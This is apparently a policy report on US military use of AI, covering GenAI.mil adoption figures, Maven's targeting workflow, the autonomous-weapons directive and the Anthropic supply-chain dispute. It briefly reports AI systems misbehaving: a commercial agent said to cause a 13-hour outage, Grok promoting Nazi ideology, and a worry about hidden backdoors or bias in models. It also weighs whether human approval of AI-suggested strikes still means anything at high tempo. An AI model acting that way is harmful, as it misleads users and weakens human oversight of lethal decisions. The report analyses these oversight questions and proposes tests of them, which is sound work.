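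In a March memorandum, the Department of the Navy launched an AI Efficiency Challenge for sailors, Marines and civilians. GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy Turns AI Adoption into ROI Competition* sets out its four steps:

1. Measure how long a routine task takes without AI.
2. Measure how long the same task takes with AI.
3. Check that the result is still good enough.
4. Enter the figures in a central Navy portal.

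This is the most serious attempt at measurement that the department has made public, and it includes a check on quality. But it is a contest meant to find and spread good ideas. The memorandum promises to recognise people with "the greatest measurable time savings", according to AFCEA, an association for defence communications and technology. People whose AI experiments wasted time have no reason to enter. Entrants time their own work, and may be faster the second time only because they have just done the task. Justin Fanelli, the Navy's technology chief, praised a senior chief in a helicopter squadron who "brought the numbers to prove it", but the article does not include her numbers.

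Submarine Force Atlantic held its own contest and named five winners on 26 August, the day of Michael's Breitbart remarks. One of them, Senior Chief Jonathan Ashton, built a workflow that compares a submarine's reactor maintenance schedule with the current state of the plant to prevent conflicts, according to Submarine Force Atlantic (2026). For a task like this, the number of conflicts the AI misses matters more than the time it saves.

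Time is also an incomplete measure of value. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) proposed a method called knowledge value-added, which expresses the value of a process's output in common units based on the output's complexity. The article concluded that AI might not repay its cost in one seemingly mundane task, because a language model may not identify what matters to the audience. Common units would help the department compare very different uses, but it would still need to ask readers whether a report was useful, since a complicated report that nobody reads could score well.

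Outsiders cannot easily fill these gaps because the department, unlike other federal agencies, does not have to publish a list of its AI uses. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) used the other agencies' lists to count generative AI projects at 11 of them and found that the total rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, but it had to leave out the Pentagon. The lists show what an agency uses AI for, though they do not prove that its projects work.

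### Errors

Without published error rates, the absence of a well-known blunder on GenAI.mil is weak evidence that the work is accurate, because most mistakes in a job description or a meeting summary would never become public. The 1st Armored Division's operations section uses AI to summarise commanders' meetings, but an operations officer in the division said that people still have to refine the final products, according to the U.S. Army's *1st Armored Division employs AI to sharpen combat edge*.

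An official U.S. Army article about an earlier tool, the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, contains a small error. The headline credits the tool with writing the article. The Army reported that the Workspace had updated 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week, and that a person would need about 10 minutes for each, or 50,000 hours. The article converts this into 5.7 years, which is correct only for someone who works day and night. One employee working normal hours would need about 24 years. The mistake made the AI look less useful than it was, and a human editor may have introduced it, but nobody caught it before publication.

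A bigger problem is that the 50,000 hours saved is based on an estimate of 10 minutes per description and leaves out any time spent checking the AI's work. Even a one-minute check of each description would take 5,000 hours, or a full work week for 125 people. If the Army did not commit that much staff time, it either checked a sample, which can be reasonable, or accepted most of the changes without checking them.

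Officials often answer questions about reliability by pointing to security. When Breaking Defense raised cases of commercial agents running out of control, including one that reportedly caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business, a Pentagon official replied that the department's agents had clearance for Impact Level 5. That clearance concerns data protection, and an agent that keeps a document secure can still summarise it wrongly. Robert Malpass, a deputy head of the CDAO, gave a more relevant answer when he praised a team that evaluates the reliability of AI workflows, but he did not give the team's results.

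In August 2023, more than two years before GenAI.mil opened, the deputy secretary of defense set up a task force to evaluate and monitor generative AI across the department, according to the CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024).

### Better evidence from government offices

In the largest of the British trials, 20,000 civil servants had access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs, for three months in late 2024. The Government Digital Service published the results in June 2025. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, but these were their own estimates, and the trial had no comparison group doing the same work without Copilot.

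The UK Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at its own pilot, which ran from October to December 2024 with 1,000 licences. Its evaluators used a diary study and interviews, and they also watched people with and without Copilot do the same tasks. The results differed by task:

| Task | Time with Copilot | Quality with Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a report | Faster | Better |
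| Writing an email | Very slightly faster | Better |
| Making presentation slides | About seven minutes faster | Worse |
| Analysing data in Excel | Slower | Worse |

Users reported in their diaries that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, but in the observed tasks they took longer with it. About a fifth of survey respondents noticed invented information in its answers. The evaluators found no evidence that the time savings made the department more productive, but they collected little data on this. Few people took part in the observed tasks, so the direction of each result is more useful than its exact size.

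Both trials are now two years old, and the models on GenAI.mil are much better, so the poor Excel result in particular may no longer hold. The difference between what people reported and what observers saw is harder to dismiss, because it reflects how badly people judge their own time, which a newer model does not fix. That is a good reason to doubt the time savings that American staff report.

A controlled experiment supports the department's optimism about drafting. In 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave short professional writing tasks to 453 college-educated workers and let a random half use ChatGPT. That half finished about 40% faster, and graders scored its work 18% higher. But the tasks were self-contained, and someone writing a report to Congress must also find and verify facts.

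*Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, from the Mack Institute at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, applies results from this and other private-sector studies to military occupations. It matches each group of military jobs to a similar civilian one and multiplies the gain by a working year of 2,080 hours. This gives a reasonable idea of the potential gain, but it assumes that a soldier benefits as much as the civilian in the original study. The institute did not observe the department's staff using GenAI.mil.

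The largest savings could come from everyday use. If the half million people who use generative AI nearly every day each saved the British average of 26 minutes, the department would gain about 217,000 hours each working day, equal to the work of 27,000 people. By Michael's figures, that is roughly 200 times what it would gain from automating every report to Congress. The estimate is rough because the British average comes from Copilot, which works inside users' documents, while GenAI.mil's users often have to copy text in and out. The saved time is also useful only if people spend it on something worthwhile.

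The department could test this cheaply. It produces thousands of similar documents a year, so it could choose at random which teams draft theirs with GenAI.mil, record all the hours spent, including time spent checking, and have reviewers grade the results without knowing which ones were drafted with the tool.

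## Do the 1.7 million use AI for intelligence and warfighting?

Some of them certainly do, but the 1.7 million figure doesn't show how many. It matches the department's count for GenAI.mil, which staff may use only for unclassified work. The main AI system for military operations is the Maven Smart System. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had a little over 100,000 users in September 2026, which is about 6% of Michael's number.

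### Two readings of the claim

In the paraphrase of Michael's August remarks, the 1.7 million use AI for "enterprise", "intelligence" and "warfighting". They don't each use it for all three, because most office employees have no part in intelligence or combat. The paraphrase is true if it means only that some of the 1.7 million work in each area, but it would still be true if 1.69 million of them used AI only for office work.

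Most of the evidence points to office work. Michael said in June that he was describing "the average employee", and Harper describes GenAI.mil as a source of commercial tools for "back-office functions and other tasks". The paraphrase fits the department as a whole much better than it fits the 1.7 million. According to DefenseScoop, Michael also said in June that every combatant command now had access to AI, though they were beginning with "simpler use cases".

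Because of the ban on secret data, analysts and planners cannot lawfully use GenAI.mil for the most sensitive parts of their jobs until the planned classified versions open.

### What an unclassified tool can do for planners

Much of the preparation for military operations, however, relies on unclassified information, such as doctrine manuals, foreign news reports, port capacities and truck fuel consumption. An officer can ask GenAI.mil to summarise what a foreign defence ministry has published, check an exercise plan against a manual, or estimate how many trucks a battalion needs for a move. Staff can also use it to outline an order, then add the real units, times and targets on a secret network.

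Some staff evidently use AI for intelligence and warfighting. The most popular agents in April included some that estimated what an operation would require and others that wrote up its lessons afterwards. A logistics sergeant in an armoured division who uses such an agent is helping to prepare for war, even though the CDAO classifies the platform as enterprise software. The number of people like this who count as using AI for warfighting ranges from many under a broad definition to almost none under a strict one.

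Michael also told the Hudson Institute that AI could help with the aerodynamics, physics and mathematics of weapons design, and could speed up work on "digital twins", the computer models that engineers use to test a weapon before building it. He was talking about AI in general, though, and a chatbot on an unclassified network can do only a small part of that work.

### The Maven Smart System

Maven is a command system that shows many kinds of military data on one screen. Palantir supplies the software, and the government owns the platform. According to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026), Maven's data include satellite imagery, objects that software has detected in drone video, troop records, logistics and the state of supply chains. Maven has versions for unclassified, secret and top-secret work, so its users can do things that are forbidden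 on GenAI.mil.

The exact procedure differs between commands, but a target typically moves through software of this kind as follows:

1. Image-recognition software scans drone video or satellite pictures and marks objects that look like, say, missile launchers.
2. The system places each detection on a map with other information about the same area, such as earlier sightings and the positions of friendly forces.
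3. An analyst looks at the evidence and decides whether the object is what the software says it is.
4. If it is, staff nominate it as a target. Others check whether they may lawfully attack it and what harm an attack could do to civilians.
5. The software compares the aircraft and missiles within reach and suggests which to use and when.
6. A commander with the necessary authority approves or rejects the strike, and the order goes to a unit.
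7. After the strike, analysts use new images to judge the damage.

People make the decisions at the third, fourth and sixth steps, but the software affects what they see. If it fails to mark an object at the first step, an analyst may never see that object. Maven also uses language models, which are suited to searching and summarising written reports.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the best-known figure for how much labour this can save. It writes that several years ago the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken a team of 2,000 in 2003. That was a demonstration by a unit that had put great effort into the software, and other headquarters may not do as well.

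Maven has since spread well beyond targeting. Stanley said in September that it now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards, and that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). A Maven user may therefore work on budgets rather than intelligence or warfighting.

The department has committed to Maven for the long term. Last year it raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. In March, Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of the fiscal year, which would give it an established place of its own in the budget.

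### Are Maven's users among the 1.7 million?

Mazol, Michael's deputy, gave the Maven count and the GenAI.mil figures at the same September conference. He said about 50,000 people were using Maven in January, before the Iran campaign began, "and now we're up to over 100,000".

Mazol implied that the war caused the increase, which is plausible but not certain. In mid-May, at least ten weeks after the campaign began, Stanley told Congress that Maven had more than 50,000 users. Either his figure was out of date, like the GenAI.mil figure in the same testimony, or most of the growth came later. Mazol also said the department was extending Maven to all the commands and to the National Guard Bureau, which would have added users even without a war. He did not say whether the 100,000 had all used Maven recently or had only used it at some point.

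The users of Maven and GenAI.mil must overlap, because the same person can have an account on both. Officials have not said how many people do. If Maven's users had tried GenAI.mil at the same rate as the rest of the workforce, between 49,000 and 59,000 of them would be among the 1.7 million. The real number is probably higher, since people who use Maven work at computers and many of the department's other staff don't.

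Michael might instead have added Maven's users to his total, but GenAI.mil alone had more than 1.7 million users five days after he spoke, which leaves little room for people who used only Maven. Adding 100,000 of them would have given him 1.8 million, a number he would have had every reason to quote.

Even if all of Maven's users were among the 1.7 million, they would be only about one in 17 of that group, and some would be using it for budgets. Other classified AI tools have users too, so more than 100,000 people may use AI for intelligence or warfighting. But those tools would need many times as many users as Maven before these uses could account for a large part of Michael's figure.

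The number of Maven users has probably grown since. Vincent reported that since 1 October the Marine Corps has allowed all personnel in certain commands to have accounts on the networks they are cleared for. A source told her that this would give the Corps "unfettered access" to Maven at all three classification levels.

A shortage of secure computing power may hold the expansion back. Mazol said the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre, and Michael said secret and top-secret work needs a cloud that is cut off from other systems. Under a plan called AI Arsenal, the department has asked Congress for close to $30 billion for fiscal year 2027 for its own AI supercomputers and the infrastructure to power them.

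### AI in Operation Epic Fury

Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran, is the largest known test of these systems. Senior officials have confirmed that the armed forces used AI in the campaign but have said much less about what the AI did.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a statement on X on 11 March that AI tools could do work in seconds that used to take hours or days. The tools also let commanders filter out irrelevant information and decide faster than the enemy could react, according to the trade publication Defence Industry Europe. But Cooper said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". At a Pentagon briefing after a ceasefire had begun, he again said that humans were "always in the loop".

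Cooper ran the campaign, so he was in a position to know, but he also had good reason to reassure the public. His statement leaves open whether software proposed the targets, since a person could still have made the final decision on each one.

Michael went further at the Hudson Institute in June, saying that people develop target lists "independent of AI", in a group that is "very sophisticated at doing that". In his account, AI helps with timing. It can use the weather and the positions of US and allied forces to suggest the best moment to hit "a target that someone else has selected". This would save resources and reduce the risk of hitting friendly troops.

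Other accounts are hard to reconcile with such a narrow role. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language article, repeats earlier media reports that US planners chose targets in Iran with a version of Maven based on Anthropic's Claude. This is weak evidence, because Sputnik is Russian state media and its account is second-hand. Michael did confirm one part of it, that Maven had been using Anthropic's models, when he said in September that the department had moved all of Maven's work off them.

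CSET, a more reliable source, also points to media reports that Maven was a key part of the fast and sustained targeting in the campaign. Harper reported that Stanley said Maven helped the armed forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Stanley did not say how many of those targets were first detected by Maven.

The most likely explanation is that the officials were describing different kinds of target. Armed forces distinguish deliberate targeting, which they plan in advance, from dynamic targeting, which responds to targets that appear during the fighting. Analysts could have spent years listing Iran's air bases and missile factories without AI. Those lists would not include a mobile launcher that has just driven out of a tunnel. In 2017, Project Maven set out to find such targets quickly in drone video.

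If Michael meant only the lists made in advance, he and Stanley can both be right. But he did not say so, and his remark is therefore not good evidence that AI played no part in finding targets. The department could clear this up by publishing how many of the 13,000 came from each process, though it may regard that as secret.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The department's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023, is the current text, or at least the last one before this year's rewrite.

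Under the 2023 text, an autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The department must design both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This rule is looser than officials often suggest. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a department official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". But *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the 2012 version contained no such phrase and banned no autonomous weapon. The 2023 version kept that approach. A commander could exercise the required judgment by deciding where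 and when to release a weapon that then chooses its own targets.

The directive adds a review. Unless a weapon is exempt, senior officials must approve an autonomous design before development starts and again before units receive it. Michael's post makes him one of the three officials who decide at the first stage. The department can waive the review, but under AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, a provision of the 2026 defence act, it must notify Congress about waivers.

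The review does little to control Maven, the AI that mattered most in Epic Fury. People decide whether to act on Maven's recommendations, so it is not an autonomous weapon by this definition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would put the scrutiny where the important choices take place. It could also be hard to apply, because Maven's logistics and budgeting tools share data with its targeting tools, and reviewers would have to decide which of them count as part of the weapon.

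Commercial chatbots are even further from the directive's main subject. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that the department is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. The GenAI.mil user count is therefore unrelated to the number of such weapons.

### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and required him to review it every year after that. The new text must "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". President Trump also wants AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and commanders to remain accountable for using them lawfully.

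The 90 days ended on 3 September. That week, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* treated the update as still to come. It is unclear whether Hegseth has issued it since, so the 2023 text may still be in force.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June that a hurried rewrite could endanger US troops and allies. He asked what the department would do to limit the risks if it shortened testing, fielded weapons faster or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

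Others disagree about what needs fixing. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, thinks the existing definitions need only an update, although people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Washington Examiner article focuses less on definitions than on building human control into the systems. Human Rights Watch is more pessimistic. In *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), it took the department's February rejection of Anthropic's limits on weapons use as a clear sign that the department was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

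The rules matter more now because the department is reorganising its drone forces. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is still taking shape, and Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that its organisers had only just received deadlines.

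### Does human approval still mean anything at this speed?

Stanley's figures for Epic Fury come to about 342 targets a day, or one every four minutes. That pace alone doesn't prove that people were approving strikes without thinking, because many teams work at the same time. If a team spent an hour reviewing each target, 15 teams working round the clock could have kept up.

The drop from 2,000 people to 20 is more worrying. If the smaller team handled the same number of targets, the staff time spent on each one fell by 99%. Much of the lost time was probably spent on clerical work, such as copying coordinates between systems, and losing that is harmless. But some of it may have been spent by analysts who examined the same building separately and sometimes disagreed. A faster process could lose that check without anyone deciding to remove it.

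*Fighting with Data* (US Army War College Press, 2026) makes a broader version of this argument. In older command systems, staff collected, compared and interpreted the information themselves. AI speeds this up, but it also takes over much of the thinking, and people then work from the result. A commander who approves a strike judges a picture that software put together. He can reject what it contains, but he may not notice what is missing, such as a recent report that families have moved into the target building.

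Military leaders reply that people remain in charge. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, one said the important distinction is between AI helping with the kill chain and taking charge of it. Slower, human methods are arguably not safe either. In 1999, American planners looking for a Yugoslav military supply office located the wrong building, and NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Software that checked the coordinates against up-to-date records might have caught the mistake.

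The distinction between supporting and controlling is clear on paper but much less clear in practice. An operator's approval can add a great deal if he has time, independent information and a commander who accepts a refusal, but it adds little if he has a few seconds, sees only the software's evidence and has found it right a hundred times before. The policies of the US and its allies leave these conditions open. Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. Neither phrase sets a minimum time or amount of evidence.

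Sputnik also relayed a Western report that the department had revised its targeting doctrine. Under present rules, humans initiate an action, but the revision reportedly describes future systems in which AI initiates it under human control. It also suggests that future wars may be fast enough to require fully autonomous systems. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the revision the result of years of study. If the report is accurate, the operator's job would change from starting an attack to stopping one, which is harder to do in a few seconds.

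The department could measure whether human review works. In exercises, it could plant false targets among the software's suggestions and count how many the operators catch, first at a normal pace and then at the pace of Epic Fury. The number of suggestions that operators reject in real operations would be less informative, because a low number could mean either that the software is good or that nobody is checking its suggestions. If even 1% of 13,000 targets were mistakes, the armed forces would have struck 130 wrong places in 38 days.

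## Which companies supply the models, and on what terms?

Google, OpenAI and xAI supply the models on GenAI.mil. Anthropic was due to join them, but it refused to let the department use its Claude models for two kinds of work. The department then excluded it as a supply-chain risk. The department wants every supplier's contract to allow "any lawful use" of its models.

### The awards and the classified agreements

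On 14 July 2025, the CDAO (2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for developing AI agents. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that OpenAI had won its award a month before the other three.

On 1 May 2026 the department announced a second set of agreements, for its classified networks. The War Department's official list, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, names eight companies. Some press reports give fewer because they appeared before the list was complete. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) listed six companies, and Google separately. Michael's office added Oracle later that day, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

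| Company | July 2025 award | May 2026 classified agreement | Model on GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes | Gemini |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | ChatGPT |
| xAI (part of SpaceX by 2026) | Yes | Yes, as SpaceX | Grok |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | None |
| Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Oracle, Reflection | No | Yes | None |

The May agreements cover Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official term for more sensitive networks. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies were still settling the details of their contracts when the department announced the agreements.

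### What "any lawful use" changes

AI companies usually have a usage policy that lists things customers agree not to do with the model. A contract that allows any lawful use overrides that list, which matters when the department wants to do something legal that the supplier forbids. The override makes no difference to most people on GenAI.mil, because no supplier forbids tasks like drafting a job description.

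Suppose a military intelligence office buys phone location records from a data broker and wants a model to combine them with public social media posts to build a profile of every American who attended certain protests. Suppose also that the office's lawyers conclude this is legal because the records are for sale and the posts are public. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans would rule the project out, but a contract for any lawful use would allow it.

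The office's own staff and lawyers make the first decision under either contract. Under Anthropic's terms, they must check that the project is both legal and permitted by the contract. If the company discovered a breach, it could object, stop supplying new models or go to court. Under a contract allowing any lawful use, the staff and lawyers check only that the project is legal, and the supplier has no say. A judge could still overrule them, but only if someone with the right to sue found out about the project.

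A supplier's ban is also hard to enforce. Anthropic's limits on the department were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see the department's prompts, so it would probably have learned of a breach only from a contractor or a leak.

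A supplier that agrees to any lawful use may also have to retrain its model or remove filters before the department can do everything the contract allows, because accepting the clause does not by itself change how the model behaves. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners had to fix this, although the contract was not in dispute.

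### How the dispute with Anthropic began

The department had used Claude since 2024. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 it helped approve Claude for Level 5 data, the grade that GenAI.mil requires. Anthropic's restrictions applied throughout, and officials had not described them as a security risk.

The dispute started in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the department discussed adding Claude to the GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic's terms for the department already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions, but would not permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

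Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, from December until early March. Hegseth's January memorandum required the clause in all AI contracts. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

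Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the department. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. Yet on 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and on 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

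### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth relied on two supply-chain-risk laws, one from 2010 and one from 2018, which are meant to keep compromised products out of government systems. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 law, so Anthropic sued there as well as in a district court in California.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
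| 26 March | California district court | Blocked the government's measures for the time being |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
| 27 August | California district court | Ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims and set aside the designation under the 2010 law |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |

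The spring rulings left Anthropic unable to work for the department but free to work for other agencies, MeriTalk reported. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the four-page April ruling, in which the D.C. Circuit judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage the department's AI supply during a war.

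In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected most of the government's case. She found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had it. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. The government's remaining argument was its distrust of Anthropic, which officials linked to the company's "hostile" statements in the press. Lin concluded that they had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech.

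She also criticised Michael for writing the risk assessment while he was negotiating with the company. The department's regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result four weeks later, partly because the 2018 law is broader. The 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "subvert" a system, while the 2018 law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, so it could build its restrictions into a future model, and the department could not keep using old versions forever.

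Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate", which comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage", must mean something similarly deceptive, so an open disagreement about contract terms would not qualify.

The two courts' rulings on the statutes are compatible, and the D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older one. But their findings on free speech conflict. Lin found that officials were retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism, while the majority found that they had acted because the company refused a contract term.

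On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided whether to grant the request by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

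Until the court acts, the department and its contractors must keep Claude out of the department's systems. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business, including its work with other agencies. A win for Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit would not put Claude on GenAI.mil, since the department could still choose other suppliers.

### Who has the better argument?

The department's best argument is that armed forces at war can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful operations. Michael said Anthropic had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. If that is accurate, a commander might have had to wait for a private company's permission during an attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a similar point about "operational uncertainty". He works for the America First Policy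 Institute, a think tank, and supported the department in court. A democratic argument also supports the department's position, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive.

Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. This episode is weaker evidence, because Anthropic took no action to stop the use and Amodei told the department he had no objection to it.

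Anthropic's best argument is that a company knows where its own model fails. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. A search that would once have taken thousands of analysts may be legal mainly because nobody expected it to be practical. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

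The department's argument is a good reason to buy a different model, which even Lin agreed it could do, but a much weaker reason to label Anthropic a security risk, particularly since Hegseth had threatened a week earlier to make the company keep supplying the same model. The department's best reply is that Claude would remain in contractors' products even if the department refused to buy it directly. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could probably deal with subcontractors, but the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than examine every contractor's use of Claude.

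### What the other suppliers accepted

The department said the May agreements were for "lawful operational use", and Oracle (2026) described its own as "for lawful use". These are summaries in press releases, so the contracts could contain exceptions. But Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it.

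OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff. OpenAI had just won business that Anthropic had lost, so his description is not neutral.

Google's agreement reportedly includes wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two subjects on which Anthropic refused to compromise. Whether it binds the department depends on the exact terms. If Google says only that its model is not intended for these uses, the wording is just a warning. If the department promises not to use the model for them, Google could hold it to that promise. A promise to follow existing law and policy would add little, because the law already binds the department and the department can rewrite its own policy.

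The department probably did not make Google a binding promise that went beyond the law. It had ended its relationship with Anthropic over the same kind of promise two months earlier, and making one to Google would have undermined its position in court. Even a binding promise would be hard to enforce if Google, like Anthropic, cannot see what staff do with its model on classified networks.

Suppliers now also negotiate under the threat of the same designation. Henderson warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk becoming a "national security threat" itself. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn a law against foreign spying into a way to coerce contractors. Some OpenAI and Google employees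 also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their employers had meanwhile agreed to supply the department's classified networks.

### Objections to Grok

The objection to Grok concerns the model's behaviour, not its contract. When xAI won its award in July 2025, the public version of Grok had recently promoted Nazi ideology, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon aims to bolster national security with major investments* (2025). An employer that uses AI for personnel documents has good reason to worry about a model with that history. The model might also summarise candidates with a slight bias, which would be harder to notice than open praise for Nazis.

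When Vincent asked about the August additions to GenAI.mil, a department official said that a range of models gives staff the tools they need and keeps the department from depending on one supplier. This is a good reason to have several suppliers, but it does not explain why Grok should be one of them. Grok's Level 5 clearance covers only data security, so it doesn't answer the objection either.

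A better defence is that the incident happened more than a year before staff got Grok and involved a public chatbot rather than the government version. AI models change a lot in a year, and anyone who distrusts Grok can use Gemini or ChatGPT on the same site.

In his case against Anthropic, Michael warned that Claude was a black box that could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". That objection applies to any model whose maker controls its training, including Grok. The department could answer it by giving all three models on GenAI.mil the same personnel files, varying only details such as names and religions, and publishing how often each model's assessment changed.

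## What rules, training and outside checks apply?

People who use GenAI.mil for official work must check what the AI produces and are responsible for any mistakes they miss. By June 2026, only about 3% of users had signed up for the department's training on the platform. Neither Congress's auditors nor the department's inspector general appears to have published an audit of it.

### The rules for users

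Michael said in June that the policies for GenAI.mil "are written out clearly", DefenseScoop reported. They are written down, but users have to look in several places to find them. The Marine Corps order of January 2026 still cites interim department guidance from October 2023, two years before the platform opened. *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains the most detailed service rules. The U.S. Army (2024) gave its users similar instructions. Both services wrote these rules for generative AI in general, before GenAI.mil existed.

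| Subject | Rule | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sensitive unclassified information and 36 kinds of personal data allowed; health records and classified information banned | Semper Admin Portal |
| Checking | Verify any output before official use | Marine Corps order |
| Labelling | Label documents made wholly or partly with AI | U.S. Marine Corps, U.S. Army |
| Records | Keep documentation of official products made with AI | Semper Admin Portal |
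| Privacy | Expect none for anything typed in | U.S. Marine Corps |
| Mistakes | The user answers for the finished product | All of the above |

A Marine who reads only the January order would still think that GenAI.mil bans all personal data.

The labelling rule is hard to apply because, taken literally, it covers even an email whose grammar Gemini corrected. The half a million people who use AI almost every day are unlikely to label every such email. The Marine Corps softens the rule by letting users judge whether a document needs to cite the AI.

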